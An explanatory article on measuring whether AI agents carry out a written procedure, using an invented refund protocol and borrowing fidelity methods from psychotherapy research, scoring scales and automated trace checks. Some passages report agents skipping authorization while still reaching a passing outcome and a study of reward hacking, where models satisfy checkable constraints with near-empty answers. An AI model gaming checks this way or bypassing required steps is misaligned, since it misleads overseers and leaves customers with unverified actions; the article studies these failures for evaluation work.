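# Measuring whether AI agents carry out a specified procedure, not just sound compliant

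## What it means to follow a procedure faithfully

Fidelity is the extent to which a person or a machine carries out a written procedure as intended. Psychotherapy researchers measure it because a talking treatment consists only of what happens during the session, and a therapist can agree with the manual but still spend the hour on something else. Companies that use AI agents for refunds, bookings and account changes face a similar problem. An agent can reply politely, cite the rules and even reach the right result without carrying out the steps in its instructions. Researchers in both fields call the written procedure a protocol.

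### A refund protocol and two runs

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent handle refunds under this protocol:

1. Verify the customer's identity.
2. Look up the order.
3. Check that the order is still inside the 30-day return window.
4. State the refund amount and get the customer's confirmation.
5. Issue the refund.

Throughout the procedure, the agent must also escalate any order above $200 to a human colleague instead of refunding it, and it must never promise an exception.

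A customer wants to return a kettle and mentions the order number, the price ($48) and that it was delivered twelve days ago. The table shows two invented runs. In both, the customer answers every question and agrees to the refund.

| Protocol step | Agent's reply, identical in both runs | Tool calls in the bare run | Tool calls in the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | "Thanks, I've confirmed your details." | None | `verify_identity`: match |
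| Look up order, check window | "I've checked our policy and your order qualifies." | None | `get_order`: $48, delivered 12 days ago; `get_policy`: 30 days |
| State amount, get confirmation | "That's $48 back to your card. Shall I go ahead?" | None | None needed |
| Issue refund | "Done. Your refund is on its way." | None | `issue_refund`: success |

Someone who reads only the replies cannot tell these runs apart, because what the customer typed happened to match the shop's records. The agent repeated the customer's message in the bare run but read the same facts from the records in the full run.

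The two runs left the shop's database in different states, because only the full run recorded a refund. But if the agent in the bare run had finished by calling `issue_refund` with the figures the customer gave, the database would also have matched, even though the agent had issued the refund without verifying the customer, opening the order or checking the date.

### Traces and end states

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. Some of the text the model writes is a tool call, which is a request that names a function and its arguments, such as `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount. The software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next message or makes its next call. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software the "harness" and points out that evaluating an agent means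 evaluating the model and the harness together.

The trace is the full record of a run, including its messages and its tool calls with their arguments and results. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

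Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare agents, mostly score the outcome. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, object that this gives the same score to an agent that follows every required step and one that bypasses authorization along the way. They call the run that bypasses authorization a "corrupt success".

There are still decent reasons to score outcomes. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used customer-service benchmark, an agent deals with a simulated customer and a retail or airline database. Each task has only one correct final database state under the policy, and the benchmark compares the agent's final state with it. It also checks that the agent's replies contain any facts the customer asked for, such as an amount of money. The conversation can therefore take any route, and a few lines of code can score it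 without a human judge. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also relies on the database because it provides an unambiguous criterion.

Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for following the policy. An agent might pass even if it issued a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires.

Some newer benchmarks score more of the trace. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) gave each of 555 business tasks its own set of checks on the agent's actions, their arguments and order, the replies and the final records. A run passed only if it met every check. A language model judged the replies, seeing only the customer's instructions and the visible messages, much like the reader of the two refund runs. Across sixteen systems, 650 runs satisfied that judge but failed at least one other check, about one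 in ten of the runs that had a reply to judge. Customer support was the hardest of the nine business areas, with an average success rate of 56%, about 21 points below the next hardest.

A polite tone doesn't show that an agent followed the procedure either. Cao and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench and had a language model score the traces. All three models got a perfect 1.00 for tone, but their scores for policy compliance ranged from 0.36 to 0.91.

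### Why therapy trials check the treatment

Researchers in a drug trial know what is in the pill, but in a trial of two talking therapies, they can only tell which treatment was given by examining what the therapists did. If nobody checks, a finding of "no difference" may mean that both groups received the same treatment.

Something close to this may have happened in the US National Institute of Mental Health's depression study, one of the most carefully run trials in the field. The study compared interpersonal therapy, which focuses on the patient's relationships, with cognitive behaviour therapy (CBT), which focuses on patterns of thought, and found them about equally effective. The therapists had detailed manuals and training, and reviewers checked tapes of the sessions.

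Ablon and Jones (2002), in *Validity of Controlled Clinical Trials of Psychotherapy*, asked experts in CBT and interpersonal therapy to describe an ideal course of their treatment by rating 100 statements about what therapist and patient do. Judges who did not know which therapy they were reading then rated 128 existing transcripts, from 64 patients, on the same statements. The CBT sessions resembled the CBT ideal (an average correlation of 0.64, on a transformed scale) far more than the interpersonal ideal (0.18). The interpersonal sessions also resembled the CBT ideal (0.57) more than their own (0.39).

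The two groups of patients may still have received different therapies. The interpersonal sessions came closer to the interpersonal ideal than the CBT sessions did, and an earlier study of the same trial had reliably distinguished the treatments using a scale built around each therapy's specific techniques. Ablon and Jones acknowledge that their own instrument avoids the vocabulary of any one school, which may make common ground easier to see. Manuals and adherence checks seem not to have settled which treatment the trial tested, and the answer seems to depend partly on the measure.

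*Testing the Integrity of a Psychotherapy Protocol* (Waltz, Addis and colleagues, 1993) recommended that trials include a manipulation check, meaning evidence that what the experimenters meant to vary did vary. In therapy trials, this meant confirming that therapists followed the manual and did so competently. *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Treatment Integrity Measurement* (McLeod, Southam-Gerow and Weisz, 2009) cites a review of 226 child therapy studies from 1962 to 2002, in which 32.2% used any such check. A later review of 147 child and adult studies found adequate measurement in 3.5%.

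### Adherence, competence and differentiation

That later review, *Treatment integrity in psychotherapy research* (Perepletchikova, Treat and Kazdin, 2007), defines integrity, another word for fidelity, as the degree to which therapists deliver an intervention as intended. By the time McLeod and colleagues wrote, psychotherapy researchers broadly agreed that integrity has three components.

**Adherence** is whether the therapist or agent did the prescribed steps and avoided the prohibited ones. For the refund agent, that means verifying identity first, opening the order, checking the date, and completing the remaining steps in order, without promising exceptions. An agent can avoid everything prohibited and still fail to do what is required. In a separate analysis of tasks that ruled out certain actions, arguments or changes to records, Banerjee and colleagues found that agents avoided everything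 forbidden in 91.2% of runs but completed the whole task correctly in only 66.8%. An agent that does nothing will never issue a forbidden refund, so counting only violations makes a passive agent look more adherent than it is.

Conditional steps need care too. The kettle cost $48, so neither run could show whether the agent obeys the rule about orders above $200.

**Competence** is how well the steps were done, including their timing and their fit to the case. Fairburn and Cooper (2011), in *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training*, compare it with surgery. Adherence is choosing the right operation, and competence is operating skilfully. A therapist can adhere but lack competence, by "doing the right things badly". The refund agent can fail in the same way, even when its trace shows every required call in order. For example, it might state the amount in the middle of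 a long paragraph about delivery times, then take "fine, whatever, just hurry up" as confirmation. Or it might verify a customer who has lost access to their old email address by asking for that address four times.

**Differentiation** is whether the conduct can be told apart from that of someone following a different protocol, or none. The interpersonal therapists in the depression trial had trouble with this. For the refund agent, a rival protocol might be to keep customers happy and refund anything under $50. An agent following either protocol would refund the $48 kettle, and an agent with no protocol might well do so too. Testing whether the shop's instructions shape the agent's conduct requires cases where the two protocols lead to different decisions, such as a $48 order that arrived 34 days ago. Fairburn and Cooper note that differentiation can count as part of adherence, since adding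 elements from another treatment often breaks a prohibition. There is some reason to keep it separate for agents, because an agent may do the right thing out of general habit and stop when the habit conflicts with the protocol.

Fairburn and Cooper would drop the distinction between adherence and competence in routine clinical practice. They argue that patients need the right things done well, so a high score on either is worth little without the other. A shop manager might feel the same way about an AI agent, but the distinction is useful to whoever has to repair it. A programmer can enforce adherence by blocking `issue_refund` until `verify_identity` has succeeded, but no comparable lock will give the agent the competence to notice that the customer has misunderstood the amount.

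None of the three components is the same as getting the right result. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) wrote checklists of required steps for research questions and scored agents against them. On a question about a Formula One race, one agent scored 97 out of 100 for compliance and got the answer wrong. Another scored 84 and got it right, but added up the points itself instead of using the code tool the checklist required. Whether closer adherence tends to produce better results is an empirical question that is harder to answer than it looks.

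### How far two raters agree

A rater is a person or model that applies these definitions to score a session or trace. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently independent raters give the same scores to the same material. Raw agreement overstates reliability because two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck in yes-or-no and other categorical judgments. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance, then

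κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two raters each judge whether the agent followed the refund protocol in 100 traces. Both pass 85 traces and both fail 5. They disagree on the other 10, with each rater passing five that the other fails. They agree on 90 traces, so the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.90.

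Each rater passed 90 traces and failed 10. Two raters handing out verdicts at random in those proportions would both pass a trace with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. So *p*ₑ is 0.82, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A common rule of thumb calls that kappa moderate, and a stricter one would discount any conclusion based on it. Kappa is this low because violations are rare. If half the traces had contained violations, and the raters had both passed 45, both failed 45 and again disagreed on 10, agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80.

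Some statisticians consider this sensitivity to rare categories a defect of kappa, and adjusted versions exist. But the low figure is still informative for anyone looking for violations, because the raters agreed on only 5 of the 15 traces that at least one of them flagged.

Competence usually calls for a graded score, say from 1 to 7, and there a near miss should count for more than a wild disagreement. The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In its simplest form it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the traces:

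ICC = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

With a true variance of 1.0 and an error variance of 0.25, the ICC is 0.80. If the agents are about equally good, so that the true variance falls to 0.25, the same raters making the same errors get an ICC of 0.50. Some versions of the ICC also count it as disagreement when one rater is always a point harsher than another, and others don't, so a reported figure means little unless the version is named.

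Neither statistic shows that the raters are right. Two people who read only the replies could agree perfectly that both kettle runs followed the protocol, even if one of them had not.

### Where the comparison with therapists is weak

Software can record every tool call an agent makes, with its arguments and result. A therapy session leaves at best a recording, and a rater has to infer from it what the therapist was doing. McLeod and colleagues consider direct observation the gold standard for measuring fidelity, but also slow and expensive. As a result, Fairburn and Cooper report, raters tend to score few sessions, the therapist often picks which ones, and the rater is sometimes a supervisor who has already formed an opinion. A shop using an agent can avoid most of these problems, because a short script can check the order of the calls in every trace from the past year.

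The shop can also present the agent with the same customer, order and database a hundred times. No therapist meets the same patient twice in the same state. Some patients also make it much easier to keep to a protocol than others, so a therapist with an easy caseload can appear skilled. Standardised role plays, which medical schools use in examinations, are about the closest therapy comes to repeating a case.

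Reruns matter because an agent's behavior varies between runs even when nothing else changes. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts, which will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. One run in which an agent follows the procedure is therefore weak evidence that it will do so with the next customer.

These advantages are limited because a rerun needs a customer, and in τ-bench and related benchmarks another language model plays that role. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that such simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. Cao and colleagues found runs in which the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to act. The benchmark sometimes scored these runs as successes.

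An exact log is also more useful for measuring adherence than for measuring competence. It proves that the agent called `verify_identity`, but, as in therapy, someone still has to judge whether the customer understood what they were agreeing to. The log also helps only those who can see it. Gritta and colleagues insist that a rater needs the whole trace, which requires access to the system's internals, and a customer or an outside auditor may have only the replies.

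## Turning a written protocol into items that can be scored

A fidelity scale lists what a rater should look for in a session or trace and gives rules for scoring it. Psychotherapy researchers have tended to write a new scale for each manual. *A review of treatment adherence measurement methods* counted 249 different methods in 341 articles published between 1980 and 2008. Researchers had reported reliability or validity for only 35% of these methods, and the link between scores and patients' progress for 10%. A company with its own refund protocol will probably have to write its own scale too, but it can follow the steps psychotherapy researchers use to write theirs.

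### From the manual to a list of items

The first step is to identify the active ingredients, the parts of a procedure that its designers believe make it effective. For CBT with anxious children, the checklist in *Sustaining clinician penetration, attitudes and knowledge in cognitive-behavioral therapy for youth anxiety* has six: spotting bodily symptoms, spotting anxious thoughts, relaxation, coping thoughts, problem-solving and positive reinforcement. The refund protocol is nearly a list of ingredients already, but its fourth step contains two. An agent can state the amount without waiting for an answer, or get a yes without having stated the amount. If the whole step were scored as a single item, the score wouldn't show which part the agent got wrong.

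Each ingredient then has to become something a rater can see or hear. The Cognitive Therapy Scale for Psychosis (CTS-Psy), written for CBT with people who have psychotic disorders, breaks therapy into 60 small items. Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) list them all in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, where they test language models as raters. Six items cover the session's agenda, including whether therapist and client set one, put it in order of priority and kept to it. A rater can score those from a recording. Other items require more interpretation, such as whether the therapist "seemed open rather than defensive".

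Items can be written to fit one particular session or any session. *Therapeutic adherence and competence scales for Developmentally Adapted Cognitive Processing Therapy* (Gutermann, Schreiber and colleagues, 2015) covers a treatment for traumatised adolescents that lasts 30 to 36 sessions. Therapists choose among 44 interventions to suit the patient, so a fixed checklist for session 12 would penalise them for adapting. The researchers instead wrote items that apply to any session, including one that records which interventions the therapist used, so they could rate sessions picked at random. The refund protocol has a fixed order, so a plain checklist suits it better.

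A list of required steps cannot catch prohibited acts. A therapist could complete every CBT technique on the list in half the session and spend the rest on something the manual rules out. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, point out that some adherence scales contain only prescribed methods, while others, such as the Collaborative Study Psychotherapy Rating Scale developed for the US depression trial, also contain methods the therapist should avoid. Scales that list both are better suited to measuring differentiation. Gutermann and colleagues included one item for techniques from other schools of therapy. For the refund agent, only an item for prohibited acts would show that it had promised an exception.

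### Choosing a scale and writing anchors

The simplest scale is present or absent. The checklist for anxious children uses it for its six ingredients and rates skill separately from 1 to 7. Observers can also rate how extensively the therapist used each technique. In *Linking organizational climate for evidence-based practice implementation to observed clinician behavior*, observers rated 12 CBT techniques from 1 ("not present") to 7 ("extensively"). The researchers calculated separate scores for depth and breadth to distinguish a therapist who spends an hour on one technique from one who touches briefly on six.

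Scoring extensiveness makes little sense for most of the refund protocol, because an agent that calls `verify_identity` five times has not followed it better than one that calls it once. A yes-or-no score is enough for the required steps, but a graded scale is more useful for judging how well the agent explained something.

Graded scales need anchors, which are short descriptions of the performance that earns each score. The Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021), the best-known example, has 11 items scored from 0 to 6. Six cover general skills such as understanding and pacing, and five cover skills specific to cognitive behavioral therapy. The form describes the even-numbered scores and leaves the odd ones for performances in between. On the agenda item, a therapist gets 0 for setting no agenda, 2 for a vague or incomplete one, 4 for one that names specific problems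 and satisfies both therapist and patient, and 6 for one that also fits the time, sets priorities and guides the session. A very good agenda without priorities gets a 5.

The CTRS's rating manual, which Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck wrote in 1980, explains that the descriptions matter because raters bring their own ideas of what a number means. The harshest gave a 1 whenever a therapist was unsatisfactory, and the most generous gave a 5 to someone who had merely "tried hard". Young and Beck told raters to follow the descriptions even when the result did not match their gut feeling.

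The CTRS and the CTS-Psy cover much the same behaviour at different levels of detail. The CTRS has a single score for the agenda, so the rater has to weigh a missing priority against a well-chosen topic. The CTS-Psy has six smaller questions about the agenda, and the answers are combined arithmetically. Smaller questions make it easier to see what went wrong, but they can miss how the parts fit together, so an agenda could pass all six checks and still be a poor choice for the patient.

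### Trying the scale out

Problems with wording usually appear when people try to use the scale. Gutermann and colleagues had two raters score ten videos, note where the items caused trouble and revise the items. They left those videos out of the later analysis. Three experts then rated each item's relevance and appropriateness from 0 to 3, but this was a rather weak check because all three had co-written the paper.

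Revising a scale can remove many of its items. *It's not just the Therapist* describes a questionnaire on multisystemic therapy, a family-based treatment for adolescents. Agency staff phoned parents every month and used 26 items to ask about their therapist. The developers later wrote 12 more about school, friends and neighbourhood. After statistical analysis, they dropped about a quarter of each set, keeping 19 of the old items and 9 of the new ones.

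Suppose the first draft of the refund scale requires the agent to call `get_policy` before it offers a refund. In a pilot, two raters might disagree about a trace in which the agent skipped that call because the 30-day limit was already in its instructions. The draft is stricter than the protocol, which only says to check the date. A better item would require the agent to have read a delivery date inside the 30-day window before it offered the refund.

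### Steps that an agent was right to leave out

A yes-or-no item treats every omission as a failure, even when the step would have been wrong. The CTS-Psy avoids this by giving the therapist one of three codes: 1 for appropriately including a step, 0 for inappropriately omitting it, and 9 for appropriately omitting it. The final scoring counts a 9 as a 1.

The codes have no category for a step that the therapist included but should have left out. They cover only the other three combinations of whether a step was called for and whether the therapist did it. The refund agent would make this kind of error if it escalated a $48 kettle to a human colleague, which would keep the customer waiting for no reason and waste the colleague's time. An agent that escalated everything would get full marks on a scale that only checks whether it escalated expensive orders.

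To use the 9 correctly, a rater must also know when a step was due. The manual in Pillai and colleagues' study schedules social skills training for weeks 7 and 8. If the therapist was right to leave it out before then, each of its six items should have received a 9, and therefore a point, in weeks 1 to 6. But the language model that scored the sessions gave them an average of only 1.3 out of 6 in those weeks, rising to about 3.2 in weeks 7 and 8. Pillai and colleagues treat the rise as evidence that the scores follow the manual. The rise does suggest that the model detected the training when it happened, but the low early scores suggest that it counted many justified omissions as mistakes.

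A final problem with these codes is that a clumsy inclusion and a skilful one both score 1. *Cognitive behavioural therapy versus supportive therapy for persistent positive symptoms*, a German trial, kept the three codes but added a five-point quality scale because its planners worried that too many therapists would reach the top score.

### Why adherence and competence scores come out almost the same

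Raters using the Cognitive Therapy Adherence and Competence Scale (CTACS) give each of its 25 items one score from 0 to 6 for adherence and another for competence. In *Psychometric Properties of the Norwegian Version of the Cognitive Therapy Adherence*, Lervik, Knapstad and colleagues (2021) used the scale on 333 recorded sessions with 132 patients and found a correlation of 0.97 between the average adherence and average competence scores. The scale's original developers had found 0.96. The correlations were this high even though both teams had placed special emphasis on the distinction between adherence and competence when they trained their raters.

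A correlation of 0.97 means that the adherence and competence scores share about 94% of their variation, so the second score adds almost no information. The correlation was also higher than the agreement between two raters who scored competence in the same sessions (an ICC of 0.80), so a rater's adherence score predicted that rater's competence score better than another rater's competence score did. This is what we would expect if each rater formed a single opinion of the session and based both scores on it.

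Young and Beck had seen this in raters decades earlier. Raters who thought a therapist was good tended to give high scores for everything, and Young and Beck called this halo effect the most serious problem they had observed. They suggested that raters write down positive and negative observations while listening, instead of forming one overall impression. Gutermann and colleagues had raters record how much they liked the therapist after ten minutes of video, then try to keep that feeling out of their scores.

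It is hard to tell how well this worked. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the items in a scale rise and fall together, has a maximum of 1. It was 0.96 for Gutermann and colleagues' competence scale but 0.59 for their adherence scale. The high figure may partly reflect a halo effect, or it may be that therapists who are skilful in one respect are usually skilful in others. The low figure would be a problem for a scale meant to measure a single trait, but it is less worrying in a checklist, because there is no reason to expect an agent that forgets to check the date to also forget to verify identity.

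The wording of the scales probably also contributes to the overlap. The CTACS adherence scale runs from "none" to "thorough", a word that already implies praise, and the competence scale runs from "poor" to "excellent". The even-numbered competence scores have extra descriptions to guide the rater. Lervik and colleagues recommend making the adherence categories more concrete and descriptive, and asking whether the distinction between adherence and competence is meaningful for every item.

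Some of the overlap between adherence and competence scores may be real. Nobody can perform a step skilfully without performing it, so Power and colleagues treat some rating of adherence as a precondition for rating competence. Competence scales often include this precondition. For example, a therapist who sets no agenda gets 0 on the CTRS agenda item, even though raters are told to focus on skill. On such a scale, every skipped step lowers both scores, however careful the rater is. The scores may also overlap because therapists who know the manual well are better therapists.

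Correlations between adherence and competence on other scales suggest that the scoring format matters. In *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, raters gave 16 scores for competence but only one, overall, for adherence. Gutermann and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.69 from that study, and 0.63 to 0.66 from another. These studies involved different treatments and therapists, so the comparison is loose, and a single adherence item is a crude measure that would lower the correlation anyway. Still, scoring every item for both adherence and competence seems to raise the correlation, though it remains substantial otherwise. Lervik and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which different raters score adherence and competence on the same scale.

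Different raters for adherence and competence would still be watching the same therapist on the same tape. With an AI agent, the evidence can be separated too. A script can score most of the adherence items from the tool calls, and a rater who has not seen the script's results can score competence from the messages. The rater should leave a competence item blank if the agent never attempted the step, so that one omission does not count twice. But an agent that skips every difficult step will then have its competence judged only on the easy ones, so the number of blanks should appear next to the average competence score.

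### A scale for the refund protocol

The first table is an adherence scale for the refund agent, applied to two runs on the $48 kettle. In the unverified run, which is new, the agent never calls `verify_identity`, but it reads the order and the policy, states the amount, gets the customer's agreement and issues the refund. The bare run is the earlier one in which the agent made no tool calls. A 1 means the agent did a required step or avoided a prohibited act, and a 9 means it rightly left a step out.

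| Adherence item | Evidence | Unverified run | Bare run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity check returned a match before the agent opened the order | Tool calls | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Agent opened the right order before quoting an amount | Tool calls, messages | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Agent had read a delivery date inside the 30-day window before offering a refund | Tool calls, messages | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Agent stated an amount that matches the shop's record | Messages, order record | 1 | 1 |
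| 5. Customer agreed after seeing the amount | Messages | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Agent then issued one refund, for that amount | Tool calls | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Conditional: agent escalated an order above $200 | Tool calls | 9 | 9 |
| 8. Prohibited: agent refunded an order above $200 itself | Tool calls | 1 | 1 |
| 9. Prohibited: agent promised an exception | Messages | 1 | 1 |
| **Total, counting 9 as 1** | | **8 of 9** | **5 of 9** |

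An agent handling a $300 order could fail item 7 or item 8 alone, so the two are not duplicates. If it did nothing, it would fail item 7 by not escalating, but pass item 8 because it issued no forbidden refund. If it refunded the order and then told a colleague, it would pass item 7 and fail item 8. For an order of that size, items 4 to 6 should be coded 9 as long as the agent left those steps out. A needless escalation of a cheap order should get a 0 on item 7, with a note that the mistake was doing too much.

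The second table covers competence. Its lowest anchors describe steps the agent did badly, because the first table already counts skipped steps.

| Competence item | 0 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting informed agreement | The amount is hard to find, and the agent treats an unclear reply as a yes | The amount is clear, but the agent overlooks a sign of doubt | The agent gives the amount and where it will go, asks directly and clears up any doubt |
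| Fitting the identity check to the customer | The agent repeats a request the customer has said they cannot meet | The agent offers another way after the customer asks for one | The agent offers another way as soon as the difficulty appears |
| Explaining the decision | The explanation is wrong or confusing | The agent says whether the order qualifies, but not why | The agent explains why this order does or does not qualify, and what happens next |

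In the unverified run, the agent wrote "That's $48 back to your card. Shall I go ahead?" and got a plain yes, which earns a 6 for informed agreement. The agent said the order qualified but not why, so it gets a 3 for the explanation. The identity item stays blank, so the average is 4.5 out of 6, based on two items.

### Averaging and gating

If every item counts equally, the unverified run scores 89% for adherence. It would pass if the shop's pass mark were 80%, even though the agent sent money without knowing who was asking. Suppose another agent verified the customer and did everything else correctly, but repeated the $48 price from the customer's message before opening the order. That agent would fail only item 2 and also score 89%.

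Averaging lets good performance on one item make up for bad performance on another. The average also depends on how the author divided the protocol into items. The bare run lost two points for never opening the order, because the scale has one item for opening it and another for the delivery date. Points that no run could lose on this case are a bigger problem. The bare run scored 56%, but three of its five points came from the escalation rule and the two prohibitions. A $48 order could not trigger the escalation rule or the first prohibition, and the second did not come up because this customer did not ask for an exception. On the six required steps alone, the bare run scored 2 out of 6.

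Gating instead fails the whole run for one serious breach, whatever else the agent did well. With a gate on identity checks, the run that skipped the check fails, but the run that quoted the price too early can still pass. Cao and colleagues argue for gating because most agent evaluations let good scores offset violations. They applied six yes-or-no gates to their τ-bench runs, including ones for policy violations, false statements and disregard for what the customer wanted. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes failed at least one gate. Depending on the model and domain, agents succeeded in all four attempts at a task 18% to 58% of the time without the gates, and 2% to 24% of the time with them. The gates also changed the ranking of the models.

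Some of that fall may come from scoring errors, since a language model decided whether a run had passed each gate. If a rater wrongly reports a violation 5% of the time on each of six independent gates, more than a quarter of perfect runs would fail under gating, because the probability of passing all six is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. Under averaging, one false alarm on a nine-item scale lowers the score by 11 points out of 100.

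A weighted average can only partly reproduce the effect of a gate. If the identity check counted three times as much as any other item, the unverified run would score 8 out of 11, or 73%, and miss the 80% pass mark. But a run that verified the customer and made three minor mistakes would get the same score. To fail a run alone, an item needs more than a fifth of the total weight, and at most four items can have that much.

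Clinical assessors sometimes combine the two rules. *Mental healthcare in paediatric epilepsy clinics* used the national standard for the revised CTRS, which has 12 areas of skill. To pass, a therapist needs at least 50% of the marks overall and at least a 2 in every area. The overall mark allows for some unevenness, and the minimum stops strong scores elsewhere from making up for a very poor area. The bare refund run would meet a 50% pass mark but fail any rule that set a minimum for every required step.

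The choice between gating and averaging depends mostly on whether doing well elsewhere could make up for the breach. A clear explanation doesn't help a customer whose refund went to a stranger, so the identity check should be a gate, as should the prohibitions on refunding expensive orders and promising exceptions. Gates work best when there are few of them and the evidence is clear, as it is when a script can read a tool call. Averaging is better suited to the competence items, where each score is a fallible judgment and an agent can reasonably be stronger in one area than another. It is also more useful to a programmer trying to improve the agent. If a new version makes one serious mistake per run instead of four, its pass rate under gating is still zero, but its average goes up.

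## Automatic checks of outputs and action logs

Four of the nine items on the refund agent's adherence scale depend only on tool calls, so a script can score them without a rater. The script always scores the same trace the same way, which removes disagreement between raters on these items, but its scoring rule can still be wrong.

### Instructions that a program can verify

Researchers first automated this kind of scoring for single replies. IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, such as a length limit, a required keyword or an output format. A prompt might ask for an apology to a customer in under 100 words that includes the word "refund". A program checks the reply by counting the words and searching for the keyword. *LIFT* (2026), which presents a newer benchmark, credits IFEval as the first to measure instruction-following.

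Some of IFEval's successors made the constraints harder or more varied. IFBench (2025) has 294 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, and MulDimIF (2025) has 1,200 samples that code can score, according to *Experience is the Best Teacher* (2026). Others moved towards requirements that no simple program can check. AdvancedIF (2026) has 1,645 prompts with an average of six to ten criteria each. Experts wrote the criteria, and a language model scores responses against them.

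Scoring by code does not depend on a judge model that may later be retired. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) could still use the official scoring scripts for IFEval, IFBench and MulDimIF. It needed a new judge for three benchmarks scored by a language model, because OpenAI had retired the original versions of GPT-4. Scores from before and after such a change are not strictly comparable.

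AgentIF (2025) tests longer instructions written for agents, many of which apply only under certain conditions. Schabert and Peters (2026) report in *One Step at a Time* that even the best model in AgentIF's original results followed fewer than 30% of the instructions perfectly. Many failures on conditional rules came from misjudging whether the condition was met. For example, the refund agent might be able to escalate an order correctly but misjudge whether the order is above $200.

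A reply can also satisfy every constraint without answering the request. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate, from 1 to 10, how well replies to IFBench prompts answered the underlying question. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro received only the question, gave a full explanation, and scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". IFBench's program gave that reply full credit, but the judges scored it 2.00.

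More generally, frontier models that satisfied more constraints tended to answer the questions less well, and the models with the best constraint scores lost the most quality when a constraint was added to the request. Some loss is probably unavoidable, because a strict constraint can rule out the best answer, but a response like "0 1 2 3 4" barely attempts to answer the question. Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation site, nevertheless measures instruction-following with IFBench's constraint scores alone.

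Training on the same checks makes the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues trained five small-model set-ups, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, to satisfy constraints like these. The average IFBench score rose from 27% to 45%, but answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0. The researchers then added a small bonus for replies that were about as likely, given the request alone, as those the model wrote before training. This version scored 35% on IFBench and 4.6 on quality.

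A check that the refund agent's replies contain a dollar amount and ask for confirmation would pass the bare run, even though the agent called no tools. The program has to read the trace to catch that run.

### Coverage

The simplest check on a trace is whether the agent called the tools it should have. Schabert and Peters call this coverage. If *C* is the set of tools the agent called and *N* is the set of tools the task requires, then

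coverage = |*C* ∩ *N*| / |*N*|

Refunding the $48 kettle requires `verify_identity`, `get_order` and `issue_refund`. The agent doesn't need `get_policy` because its instructions already contain the 30-day limit. The table shows coverage for the earlier runs and for a new run in which the agent does everything in the wrong order.

| Run | Expected tools called | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full run | All three | 1.00 |
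| Unverified run | `get_order`, `issue_refund` | 0.67 |
| Bare run that ends with a refund | `issue_refund` | 0.33 |
| Bare run | None | 0.00 |
| Refund first, then identity and order | All three | 1.00 |

Schabert and Peters count a run as adherent if its coverage is at least 0.5, so the unverified run passes even though the agent paid someone it had not identified. The run that refunded first gets full coverage because coverage does not depend on order. It does not depend on arguments or results either, so an agent that called `verify_identity`, learned that the details did not match and refunded the customer anyway would also get full coverage.

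Extra calls don't affect the score either. On a $300 order, the expected set would contain an escalation tool instead of `issue_refund`. An agent that escalated the order and then refunded it would have perfect coverage despite breaking one of the shop's main prohibitions.

The coverage score also depends on which calls the shop puts in the expected set. If the shop added `get_policy`, the unverified run would rise to 0.75, because the agent happened to make that call. A careful agent that verified the customer but relied on the limit in its instructions would fall from 1.00 to 0.75, so the two runs would get the same score.

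Schabert and Peters chose this loose measure because their tasks allow several valid orders and some legitimate early exits. They note that FlowBench, an earlier benchmark, is stricter and counts a call as correct only if the tool and all its required arguments match a reference sequence. The stricter measure would catch a refund for the wrong amount, but it could also fail an agent that reached the same decision through a different sequence of calls.

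### Order, preconditions and forbidden calls

A more expressive check describes how events in a trace relate to each other. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) does this with temporal logic, a formal language for stating that something always holds, eventually happens or happens before something else. Its rules can refer to the tools an agent called and to the order, number, arguments and results of those calls. The identity rule for the refund agent would require every `issue_refund` to come after a `verify_identity` that returned a match.

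A program checks each rule against the trace and calculates

compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules / weight of all the rules)

The run that never verified identity and the run that issued the refund before verifying it would both break the identity rule. The score still depends on the weights, which whoever writes the rules has to choose.

Elkoussy and Perez adapted this approach from conformance checking, a branch of process mining, which uses event logs to study how organisations carry out their work. Hospitals and factories have long used conformance checking to compare what happened with what should have happened. *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026) defines a run as conforming if the log contains every required operation and none that the process model disallows.

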